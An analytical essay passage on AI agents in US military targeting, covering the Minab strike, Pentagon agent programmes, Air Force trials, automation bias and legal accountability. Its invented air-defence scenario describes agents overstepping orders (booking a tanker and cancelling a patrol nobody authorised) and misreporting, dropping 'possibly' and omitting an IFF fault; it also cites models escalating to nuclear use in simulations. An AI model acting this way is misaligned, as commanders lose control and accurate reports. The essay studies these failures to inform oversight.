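Engineers could test the case for linked software directly by restoring the records as they stood on 27 February, running Maven's new functions on the full target list for the first day, and checking whether they flag the school and how many harmless entries they flag with it. An audit of the other thousand or so targets would be more informative. One wrong entry in a thousand would look like a lapse in an otherwise careful process, while 20 would mean that the database was unfit for a war at that speed. The Pentagon, its agencies and Palantir hold all of this material.

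## 2024 to 2026: AI agents in military planning, and whether people can check them

Before the Minab strike, staff entered candidate sites into Maven and received recommendations. The Pentagon is now adding AI agents, which split a task into steps and carry them out using other software. CSIAC's *Agentic AI Strategic Adoption in the DoD* (2025), a briefing from a Pentagon research service, describes them as able to analyse data, make decisions and act "with minimal human intervention". When agents work in a chain, each builds on the previous one's output, and the officer who approves the result may see only what the last agent produced.

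### How a chain of agents works

In an invented example, an air defence headquarters guards an oil terminal. At 02:10 its radar detects an aircraft 150 kilometres away, flying towards the terminal at 200 metres per second, and the software labels it track 3318. The aircraft will reach the terminal in 12 and a half minutes. Nobody at the headquarters knows that it is a chartered cargo plane, two hours late, with a broken transponder.

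Four agents go to work:

- The gathering agent collects whatever is on record about 3318, including radar data, IFF replies, flight schedules and intelligence reports.
- The options agent reads that file and drafts courses of action, such as calling the aircraft by radio, sending fighters to look at it, or preparing a missile battery.
- The assignment agent works out which fighters and batteries are free and whether they can get there in time.
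- The summary agent puts the result on one page for the duty officer, who approves an option or rejects them all.

Each agent is typically a language model with its own instructions and access to certain software. Another program, the orchestrator, selects which agent runs next and passes the results along. A data link such as Link 16 transmits an identity as a fixed label from a short list. Agents often write sentences to one another instead, and dropping one word from a sentence can change "possibly hostile" to "hostile".

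### From Thunderforge to Agent Network

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a military planning project. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025), it combines language models from Scale and Microsoft with a data-sharing system from the arms maker Anduril. It is supposed to automate staff work, help draft plans and test the alternatives in wargames, first for the American commands in the Pacific and Europe. Scale AI's *Thunderforge AI for American Defense* presents it as the Pentagon's first attempt to integrate AI agents into such work. Thunderforge is for headquarters that plan campaigns, where staff can spend hundreds of hours collecting data from incompatible computers.

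The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy on 9 January that includes seven projects. One of them, Agent Network, covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The strategy requires monthly reports on how quickly each project deploys its software, and calls for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. According to the strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It does not define alignment, which in AI usually means that a model does what its makers and users intend.

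Replacing models so quickly makes testing harder. If the headquarters spent two months measuring how often its options agent made mistakes, a new model could make those results unreliable the following week.

The Department of War officially launched Agent Network in June 2026. The network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Palantir, which makes Maven, supplies the foundation, and a smaller company, Lumbra, supplies technology to coordinate the agents. The department promises rigorous testing and says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". However, Tucker (2026) reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders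 new target options ‘within seconds’*.

In May, Stanley, who headed the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress that it was developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative with European Command (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). He also counted more than 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. His examples were agents that look up legislation or give guidance on the law of armed conflict, so the total is a poor measure of how many help choose targets. By October the Army's cyber command had mapped out an entire network-defence team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The Pentagon renamed its AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" in November, but the office's programmes continued, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

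### How the cargo plane becomes a bomber

At 02:11 an operator at a distant radar site types "possibly hostile" beside track 3318. The gathering agent shortens this to "reported hostile", and the options agent drafts plans for a "hostile aircraft". The summary agent then finds "hostile" in three files and reports to the duty officer that three sources agree, although the only source was the operator, who was unsure.

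*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared 180 combinations of models and team structures on finance, web research, planning and office tasks. Teams whose agents worked separately, without checking one another, amplified errors about 17-fold compared with a single agent. Teams with a coordinating agent that reviewed the work amplified them about fourfold. None of the tasks was military, so the exact factors may not apply to air defence, but the results suggest that a team's structure strongly affects how errors spread.

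The intelligence file contains a second error. A 2021 record lists the airfield from which 3318 took off as a bomber base. The bombers left in 2023 and a freight company moved in, but the gathering agent writes "the airfield is a bomber base" and omits the date. For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries by ten models and counted, among other things, cases where a finding about the past became a general statement in the present tense. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise too broadly. The database used for the Minab strike was also out of date, but its entries showed when they were last reviewed.

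The officer could also get a different answer by asking again. At 02:12 the options agent recommends sending fighters to look, but a minute later, given the same file, it recommends preparing the battery. Language models usually choose each word partly at random from the likely ones, and a different choice early in a plan can change the rest of it. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth tested five models in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), and all five gave answers that differed in meaning when asked the same question repeatedly.

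Such a fault is easy to miss in testing. If the agent wrongly recommends the battery in one run out of ten, the chance of seeing this at least once in five test runs is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

If the agents produced a faulty plan in one run out of ten, testers would need 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. This variation between runs also makes an investigation harder. Engineers could calculate the Patriot's clock error on paper and get the same number every time, but rerunning the agents may produce a sensible plan that the officer never saw. Investigators would need the original output of every agent.

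Meanwhile the assignment agent has exceeded its orders. The officer asked only for options on 3318. The agent finds that the fighters are short of fuel, so it books a tanker and cancels a patrol 200 kilometres to the south to free it. Each step serves the goal, but nobody authorised the cancellation. Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues describe similar behaviour in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), based on more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work. Their 14 types of failure include disobeying the task's specification and drifting from the task. A simple precaution would be to let the assignment agent read the tanker schedule but not change it.

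The last error is an omission. The radar site's IFF equipment failed at 01:40, and the gathering agent recorded the fault. The summary agent, limited to one page, includes "no IFF reply" but leaves out the equipment fault that caused it. Cemri and colleagues also list this error, as withholding information that another agent needs. The duty officer is left in much the same position as the watch team on the Gettysburg, who did not know that their IFF was malfunctioning.

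At 02:14 the officer reads that a hostile aircraft from a bomber base has given no IFF reply, that three sources agree, and that the agents recommend preparing the battery. Every phrase can be traced to a real record. The aircraft is still eight and a half minutes away, so the officer has time to open those records, but sees nothing on the page that would be a reason to.

### What the Air Force trials measured

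The U.S. Air Force has been testing AI tools for battle management in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Each tool does one part of the job, and few public details show how far the tools act as agents. Companies write software over about two weeks in Las Vegas, and military crews use it in simulated battles. In the first trial, in April 2025, crews worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to ExecutiveGov. Because they used the new software second, some improvement could have come from practice.

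| Trial | Task | People alone | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | About 16 minutes for three options | About eight seconds for ten options |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft a course of action | About 19 minutes, with 48% of options workable | Under a minute, with 97% workable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, match and draft in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes per task, by one officer's account | Five or six tasks in about the same time |

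Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the trial, gave the figures for DASH 2 in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor when the target was under cloud. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, was more positive in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. He said the software made errors at about the same rate as people. One company's recommendations were about 70 per cent valid, and a single correction would have raised that above 90 per cent.

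The officers' numbers are hard to reconcile. Ohlund said the machines were 16 times as fast, but taking eight seconds instead of 16 minutes is 120 times as fast. The officers may have been describing different tools or averages.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 30 per cent were invalid, as with the weaker tool, about 90 of the solutions to each problem would be bad. No crew could read all 300, so the crew depends on the software's ranking, and the soundness of the top three solutions matters much more than that of the average one.

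DASH 3 produced the most impressive result. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the best tool scored 97 per cent and that the organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. Seven teams took part, but the Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores.

Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems involving ships, space and electronic warfare, with an hour to solve them. One participant was an airman with two years' training. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company with the best tool had tidied every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could process it. Ohlund said none of the tools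 was ready for operational use.

Weather had caused the bad plan that the general gave as an example from DASH 2. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced closed airfields and delays manually. The 97 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that the earlier weakness had gone.

Even with those allowances, the tools did well. Stressed staff in a real headquarters also meet problems outside their training, and more than half of the options that people produced in DASH 3 were unworkable. But drafting a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. Suppose software performed all 13, each correctly 97 per cent of the time, with nobody correcting mistakes along the way. The whole plan would be correct with a probability of

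0.97¹³ ≈ 67 per cent.

The Air Force began linking steps in May 2026, in a trial called MASH. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, one company's tool identified objects, another's matched them with forces and a third drafted courses of action, while an orchestrator passed data between them. This chain resembles the one in the invented headquarters, so the trial could have tested whether a wrong identification at the first step went uncorrected through the last. The published results cover speed but not errors. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, the Air Force's account of a later trial called Henley, gives no figures for speed or errors.

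### Models in simulated crises

The DASH trials tested whether a plan would work. Researchers have also used crisis simulations to study how readily language models escalate, which affects the options the models would offer a commander.

Rivera and colleagues, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), let language models run eight fictional countries over 14 turns. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), setting three against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose to surrender.

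The models were playing national leaders in games built around escalation, and no officer had to approve their moves, so these results don't show that a planning tool would recommend a nuclear strike. It is also hard to know what people would have done in the same games. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with several models in a different scenario, a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on particular actions, and could be more aggressive.

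A modest bias would matter in the invented headquarters. If the options agent lists three ways to attack track 3318 but leaves out calling it on the radio, the officer can choose freely among them and still make a bad choice. Thunderforge's wargames could also lead planners to prepare for an opponent who escalates as readily as Payne's models did. The Air Force expects to rely more on such games, and *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a senior official's view that AI will transform them.

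### Do people catch the mistakes?

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, worked in the early 2000s on software for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Operators had little time to decide which missile to send to a new target, so a computer's recommendation was attractive. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Cummings warned that people tend to ignore contrary information, or stop looking for it, once a computer has offered a solution. She advised against high levels of automation where conditions change quickly and the software can't be perfectly reliable.

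Twenty years later, Horowitz and Kahn tested the tendency on 9,000 adults in nine countries, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants had to identify aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers described the adviser as tested or highly competent. A short introductory course could therefore make a crew worse at checking if it builds confidence without teaching them how the software fails.

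*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which participants saw a rapid series of images and then had to decide whether one showed an enemy or a civilian. After each decision, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most people changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

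Members of the public looking at pictures are a poor substitute for an air defence crew. Crews train together, know their equipment and are held accountable for their mistakes. They also work at night, under orders to act quickly, after weeks in which the software has nearly always been right. It isn't clear which of these differences would matter more.

Doctors are a closer comparison, since they are trained and make serious decisions with software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups assessed about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists assessed 20 per cent correctly and very experienced ones 46 per cent. Experience helped a great deal, but the experts still followed many bad suggestions.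 General training in AI may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave language-model advice to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors scored 73 per cent on diagnosis, against 85 per cent for the others.

Language models may make the problem worse because their explanations are convincing. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, notes that they can make false analysis sound persuasive, so commanders and analysts are more likely to accept it. In DASH 2, operators gained confidence when the software showed reasons for its rankings. Reasons are useful if they reveal a mistake, but the reason "three sources agree" in the invented headquarters would not reveal one.

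Some military users trust AI too little. The War Zone describes a test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Such distrust wastes a good tool, and Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions to make people comfortable with agents. Comfort is a poor measure of success, however. An American lieutenant in DASH 3 told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this had increased her trust, but nobody has published how often she and her colleagues spotted the faults in such outputs.

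The Air Force could cheaply test how well crews catch the software's mistakes. Organisers could plant ten wrong identifications or unworkable plans in every hundred and count how many the crews catch, first with plenty of time and then with little. The test should keep the same crews for weeks, because checking is likely to weaken as people get used to the software being right.

The main argument that people will check properly is that software does the paperwork, which should give officers more time to think. But an air battle manager in MASH told DefenseScoop that the tool let the team do five or six tasks in the time they used to spend on one, and the team had used the time saved to do more tasks. At that rate, a task that used to take an hour gets about ten minutes, and a commander who wants more targets will find it hard to leave officers the other 50 minutes for checking.

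### The case for letting agents check

Like the better-linked software that some experts wanted after Minab, agents could compare far more records than people can. As Ohlund said, "The computer does not forget." Several disasters would probably have gone differently if software had constantly made routine comparisons. On the Vincennes, a program could have compared the shouted reports of a descent with the altitude in Aegis. In Kunduz, a program could have checked the gunship's aim point against the no-strike list if a working link had connected them. Neither check requires a language model, but agents could extend such checks to written reports, flight schedules and maps.

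The Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* argues that agents could also reduce groupthink and the wish to please a superior. A checking agent has no career to protect, so it can object to an admiral's plan as readily as to a lieutenant's. But language models often agree too readily with their users, so the agent would need instructions to look for reasons the plan is wrong.

The benefit depends on how independent the checks are. Suppose that one agent misses one wrong identity in ten. If a second agent is equally good and its mistakes are unrelated, both will miss

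0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent.

If the first agent misses 10 per cent of cases and the second repeats half of those misses, both agents miss 5 per cent. If the second only rereads the first one's report, the figure may be close to 10 per cent. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Using a second company's model is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the two models may share errors, as two Patriot batteries running the same software can.

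Giving a checking agent different evidence helps more than using a different model. An agent checking track 3318 should start from the radar data and the flight schedules, without seeing the word "hostile". It could compare the aircraft's speed and climb with those of a bomber, search for late departures, check when somebody last reviewed the airfield's record and test whether the IFF equipment works. Within seconds, it could alert the officer that a cargo flight on the same route is two hours overdue.

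*The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's university, argues that agents are fundamentally unsuitable for military command as "primary drivers" and should support human judgement instead. Checking identifications fits that role well. Wrongly questioning a sound identification takes some of the officer's attention, and perhaps a minute that would matter in a real attack, but supplying a wrong one can lead to the loss of an aircraft. In the invented headquarters, the officer would have to decide whether to take that minute to radio the overdue cargo flight.

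## How fault is divided between software, operators, commanders and makers

Suppose the duty officer in the invented headquarters does not radio the cargo flight, and the battery shoots it down. A radar operator had typed "possibly hostile", but the agents dropped the "possibly", and the officer trusted their summary. A commander had put the agents into service, and a company had built them. Investigators first have to establish what caused the loss. Who should be held responsible is a separate question, and lawyers and philosophers disagree about it even when they agree on the facts.

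### Separating the causes

An investigator can separate the causes in four steps:

1. Replay the recorded data on the same version of the software, with the same settings. If the result differs from the recording, either the copy is not exact or a hardware fault played a part.
2. Compare the output with the specification, the document that sets out what the software should do. A mismatch is a software defect. If they match, compare the input data with the facts, because correct software may have used an old record.
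3. Compare the display with what a trained crew could reasonably notice in the time available.
4. Ask who already knew of the fault and could have acted on it.

The display is the hardest part to judge fairly, because the clues look obvious to anyone who knows that the aircraft was an airliner. A fairer test would be to show the recording to crews who have never heard of the incident, mixed in with recordings of ordinary flights and real attacks. If 18 crews out of 20 notice that the aircraft is climbing, the original crew probably made a mistake that training normally prevents. If only four notice, the display has a design fault, and replacing the crew would not help much. Even this test is a little unfair to the original crew, because the test crews know they are not in danger.

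At Dhahran in 1991, the Patriot battery had no data recorder, so engineers worked from the code and how long the system had been running. The time calculation did not do what the programmers had intended, so the error was a software defect. No crew could have noticed the Scud, because the screen showed nothing. Although the programmers had made the error, the project office in Alabama had the best chance of preventing the deaths, because it already knew of the error and could have ordered regular restarts.

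### Replaying an AI model

Replay is less reliable for a language model, which usually picks its words partly at random. Engineers can make it always take the likeliest word, but even then the output can vary, because computers round their results and the order of a sum affects the rounding. On a machine that keeps three digits,

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101.

A server may group its sums differently depending on how many requests it is handling. This can change the results slightly, which can be enough to change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. They also showed how to remove the variation, though doing so made the model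 somewhat slower.

The model may also have gone by the time investigators arrive, since the Pentagon wants to adopt new models within 30 days of their release. The flight schedules and intelligence records that the agents read will have changed too. Investigators therefore need a log that shows what happened without a rerun. For the cargo flight, it would contain:

- the exact version of each model, with a stored copy and its settings, including the seed from which the software generated its random choices
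- the agents' full instructions, and every record they read, as it stood at that moment
- every message between agents, and every command they gave to other software
- the page as the officer saw it, which records the officer opened and for how long, and what the officer pressed.

With this log, an investigator could find within minutes where "possibly" disappeared. Reruns would still help measure how likely the failure was. If the agents drop the doubt in 300 runs out of 1,000, testers should have found the fault, but if they drop it only once, testers could easily have missed it. Engineers can also remove one input, such as the old record of the bomber base, and see whether the failure rate changes, which nobody could do with the petty officer on the Vincennes. Asking the agent why it dropped the word is much less useful, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that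 has little to do with how it reached its output.

A language model's output is also harder to compare with a specification. Patriot's programmers had a definite number to calculate, but no document lists the right summary of every possible file. If the instruction was "summarise this on one page", an agent that left out the broken IFF equipment arguably obeyed it. The buyer will call this a defect in the model, and the maker will say the buyer wrote a poor instruction.

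### The last person to decide

The simplest view is that whoever gave the final order is responsible. That person had the authority to stop, knew that people could die, and accepted that responsibility with the job. Holding them responsible also gives officers a reason to check the records, which fewer would do if they could excuse themselves by saying that the software had recommended the shot. The Navy came close to this view when it found that the captain of the Gettysburg had acted unreasonably.

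The trouble with disciplining the officer who made the final decision is that the officer may have known less than anyone else involved. Other people had already chosen what appeared on the screen and how long the officer had to read it. Discipline also does not repair the equipment, which the next crew will have to use.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, develops this objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the system and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so pilots who were used to supervising it suddenly had to fly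 by hand.

The military record only partly supports Elish. The Navy's public summary of the Gettysburg incident blamed training and teamwork and left out the faulty IFF. But American officials attributed the loss of Iran Air 655 to human error and punished nobody, and they did not discipline the Patriot crews of 2003 either. Operators therefore seem more likely to be blamed publicly than punished, though public blame still does harm if it ends the search for other causes.

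Some operators are careless, though. The gunship's navigator at Kunduz never passed on that the camera operator had found a second building. Elish rightly warns that operators can be made scapegoats, but her idea does not distinguish a scapegoat from someone who made an avoidable mistake. Investigators might be able to tell the difference by showing the recording to 20 other crews and seeing how many make the same mistake.

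### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee. Society must then either do without such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

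In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could make mistakes. The commander could not foresee or control the weapon's particular choice, and nobody can punish a machine in any meaningful sense. Sparrow believes a war can be just only if somebody is answerable for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

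One reply is that a commander can often predict how many mistakes a system will make, even without knowing which ones. If tests show that it misidentifies one track in 1,000, a commander who uses it on 5,000 tracks should expect

5,000 × 1/1,000 = 5 wrong identifications.

The commander has chosen to accept about five errors. A commander who never asked for the error rate is responsible for not asking. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person who is senior enough could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Sparrow could answer that volunteering to take the blame does not make a person guilty.

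The reply closes much of the gap in responsibility. Most language models in use today do not learn on the job, so engineers can at least test the version that will be used. But criminal courts usually look for something closer to an intent to kill a particular group of civilians, which is very different from accepting a known error rate. In some disasters, several people may well be answerable even though none is guilty of a serious crime.

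On another view, commanders and states remain answerable whatever the software did. This is largely the position in international law. A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces whether or not any individual is guilty, and new software does not reduce a commander's duties. The view is sound in principle, but victims also need a court or other body that can enforce it.

### Suing the makers

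Relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the United States for operating the Vincennes negligently, and General Electric, RCA and other companies for design defects in Aegis. (The families of four passengers brought a parallel suit against the government and 12 contractors, according to the legal database Leagle.) In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of all their claims.

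The defendants argued that the case raised a political question that judges could not decide. The court disagreed, pointing out that in 1900 the Supreme Court had ordered the return of two Spanish fishing boats that the Navy had seized in wartime. The obstacle was immunity. People can sue the United States only where Congress allows it, and Congress has excluded claims that arise from combat "during time of war". The court held that this covers undeclared wars, including the fighting in the Gulf in 1988. It gave three reasons for the exclusion:

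- Congress did not want troops to hesitate in combat for fear of a lawsuit.
- War harms so many innocent people that it makes little sense to compensate only the few who are victims of negligence.
- Few Americans would want to punish troops for injuring people on the enemy's side while defending themselves.

The court also applied the exclusion to the makers, so it never decided whether Aegis had a design fault. This part of the judgment is less convincing than the rest, because engineers in an office do not make split-second decisions under fire and there is good reason to want them to be careful.

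Makers also have the government contractor defence, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot had drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, as the government's contract required. *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), also a Supreme Court decision, restates the three conditions for the defence: the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers involved.

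These conditions treat design faults and software defects differently. If the Navy approved the Vincennes's displays in detail and knew the risks, their makers would have a good defence. The defence would probably fail for the Patriot's clock error, because the code did not calculate time as it was supposed to. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* notes that courts have had to work out whether the defence also covers manufacturing defects. A coding error is hard to classify as a manufacturing defect, because it is unintended but appears in every copy.

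Even a claim about a defect may never reach trial. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (Central District of California, 1993), families of Marines killed by friendly fire in the Gulf War blamed a defective Maverick missile. The government joined the case to argue that the suit raised a political question and would expose state secrets, and the court dismissed the suit.

*Hencely* may have made such suits easier. A suicide bomber employed through the contractor Fluor had wounded an American soldier in Afghanistan, and a lower court had barred essentially all suits against contractors arising from combat under military command. On 22 April 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this bar was too broad. A contractor is protected when the government ordered or authorised what it did, but not when it departed from the government's instructions. The majority added that *Boyle* would generally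 not protect a contractor in a suit over a stock product, or over a feature that the government's specifications did not cover.

This matters for AI because the military buys many of its language models as commercial products, so a maker would struggle to show that the Pentagon specified how a model should shorten a radar operator's note. But *Hencely* was about supervising staff at a base, not designing weapons, and the victim was an American soldier. A family from Minab might still lose under *Koohi*, which held that no duty of care is owed to people killed by American fire in wartime.

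### Intent, recklessness and honest mistakes

An individual's fault depends largely on what they knew or suspected. For example, an officer might approve a strike on a building that the records list as a barracks but that turns out to be a school.

| State of mind | What the officer did | War crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Knew it was a school and approved the strike | Yes |
| Recklessness | Read a report that it might be a school, realised that this could be true and did not check | Disputed |
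| Negligence | Never looked at the date of the record, as a careful officer would have | Generally no, but possibly an offence under military law |
| Honest and reasonable mistake | Checked recent images and other records, all of which pointed to a barracks | No |

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a crime. An attacker who sincerely believed that a civilian building was a barracks is therefore not guilty of intentionally attacking a civilian building, even if the belief was careless.

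Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness should be enough for liability. Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, a statement on the Minab strike, counts serious violations committed "deliberately or recklessly" as war crimes. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held similarly in the Galić case in 2003 that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence could not. *Mistakes in War* (2024), which discusses an American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, proposes liability for recklessness. *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* (2020), by the retired Army lawyer Brian Cox, argues for excluding recklessness.

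Almost any attack near a town involves knowingly taking some risk with civilian lives, so a loose definition of recklessness could criminalise commanders who acted lawfully. But if officers are liable only for what they knew, one who suspects that a building is a school is legally safer not checking. When staff have had weeks to study a building, rewarding ignorance seems the more serious danger. That danger is less serious when an air defence crew has a minute to decide.

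Corn (2024) points out in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that war crimes in the decision to attack almost always depend on the attacker's conduct, so the death toll alone does not determine guilt. An officer who deliberately bombs a school has committed a crime even if the pupils are away that day.

### What a state must do

A state can break the law of war even if none of its soldiers has committed a crime. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military. The United States has not joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard this rule as binding on every state. Not every violation of the law of war is a war crime, as Rona points out in *The Iranian School Strike* (2026), and failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself.

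The duty to verify a target is the same whatever technology the attacker uses, but Völkerrechtsblog explains that what is feasible depends on the information, time and technical means available. A headquarters planning the first day of a war can do much more than a Patriot crew with one minute. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* says that a reasonable decision also requires a fair evaluation of the sources, data and methods behind an assessment. An officer who sees only a recommendation and a score cannot make that evaluation.

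States must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations by their own forces. Human Rights Watch adds that a state responsible for a violation owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. States may also have to answer questions about strikes by their partners in a war. On 20 July 2026, UN Special Rapporteurs (2026) wrote to Israel about Minab, citing the obligation to investigate, although the missiles that hit the school were American.

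### The law applied to Minab

*When Intelligence Fails*, Orenstein's March 2026 analysis in Just Security, separates the state's violation from any individual's crime. The school was a civilian building, so attacking it was on its face a violation. The United States holds that an attacker satisfies the rule if it reasonably and in good faith believes the target is military. Orenstein replies that a sincere but negligent belief does not make the strike lawful. Relying on data that was years out of date was probably a separate violation, since the building did not move and unclassified satellite images showed that it had become a school.

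Orenstein counts three missile impacts and asks whether anyone could have reassessed the target after the first. If the attackers could see the result and still launched the later missiles or failed to divert them, they may have breached their duty of constant care towards civilians. Orenstein also suggests that the AI system Maven may have "laundered" the old classification by making it look like fresh analysis. Engineers could test this by checking whether Maven's display showed the date of the underlying record.

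Orenstein thought a war crimes prosecution unlikely, because nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the failure was so obvious, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny that the staff either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. Lawfare argues more cautiously that individuals may be guilty if they were reckless enough.

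Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum published their two-part analysis in November, after more evidence had emerged. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines whether the strike violated the law of war, and *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) addresses the accountability of the United States. Orenstein, by contrast, goes on from the violation to look for an offence with which prosecutors could charge an individual. Orenstein wrote before CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings about old data, and before Bloomberg reported that Pentagon reviewers had criticised the reliance on Maven.

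The reported warnings strengthen the case for recklessness, but perhaps not enough to prove it. A commander who dismissed a notice reading "this entry is overdue for review" risked relying on an old record. A prosecutor would need more specific evidence, such as the analyst's note from 2019, to show that the commander consciously risked hitting a school. Nobody has reported that the commanders saw that note. On the present evidence, the Asser Institute's suggestion of intent goes too far, but its suggestion that somebody accepted the risk could still prove correct. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public quick answers after such attacks. Minab supports that view, since so much depends on what particular officers knew.

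Superiors can also be liable for crimes that their subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander "should have known" of the crime. Orenstein thinks liability unlikely here, arguing that commanders must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but Article 28 applies the conscious disregard test only to civilian superiors. The lower standard for military commanders may make no difference at Minab, because they cannot be liable under that article if no subordinate committed a crime.

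Orenstein's most practical suggestion is a charge of dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the American military code. A court martial acquitted Captain Wang of this offence after the Black Hawk shootdown. Prosecutors would have to prove that a person knew or should have known of a duty and neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. The commanders who bypassed the warnings are the most likely candidates for the charge, if the rules required them to recheck the intelligence.

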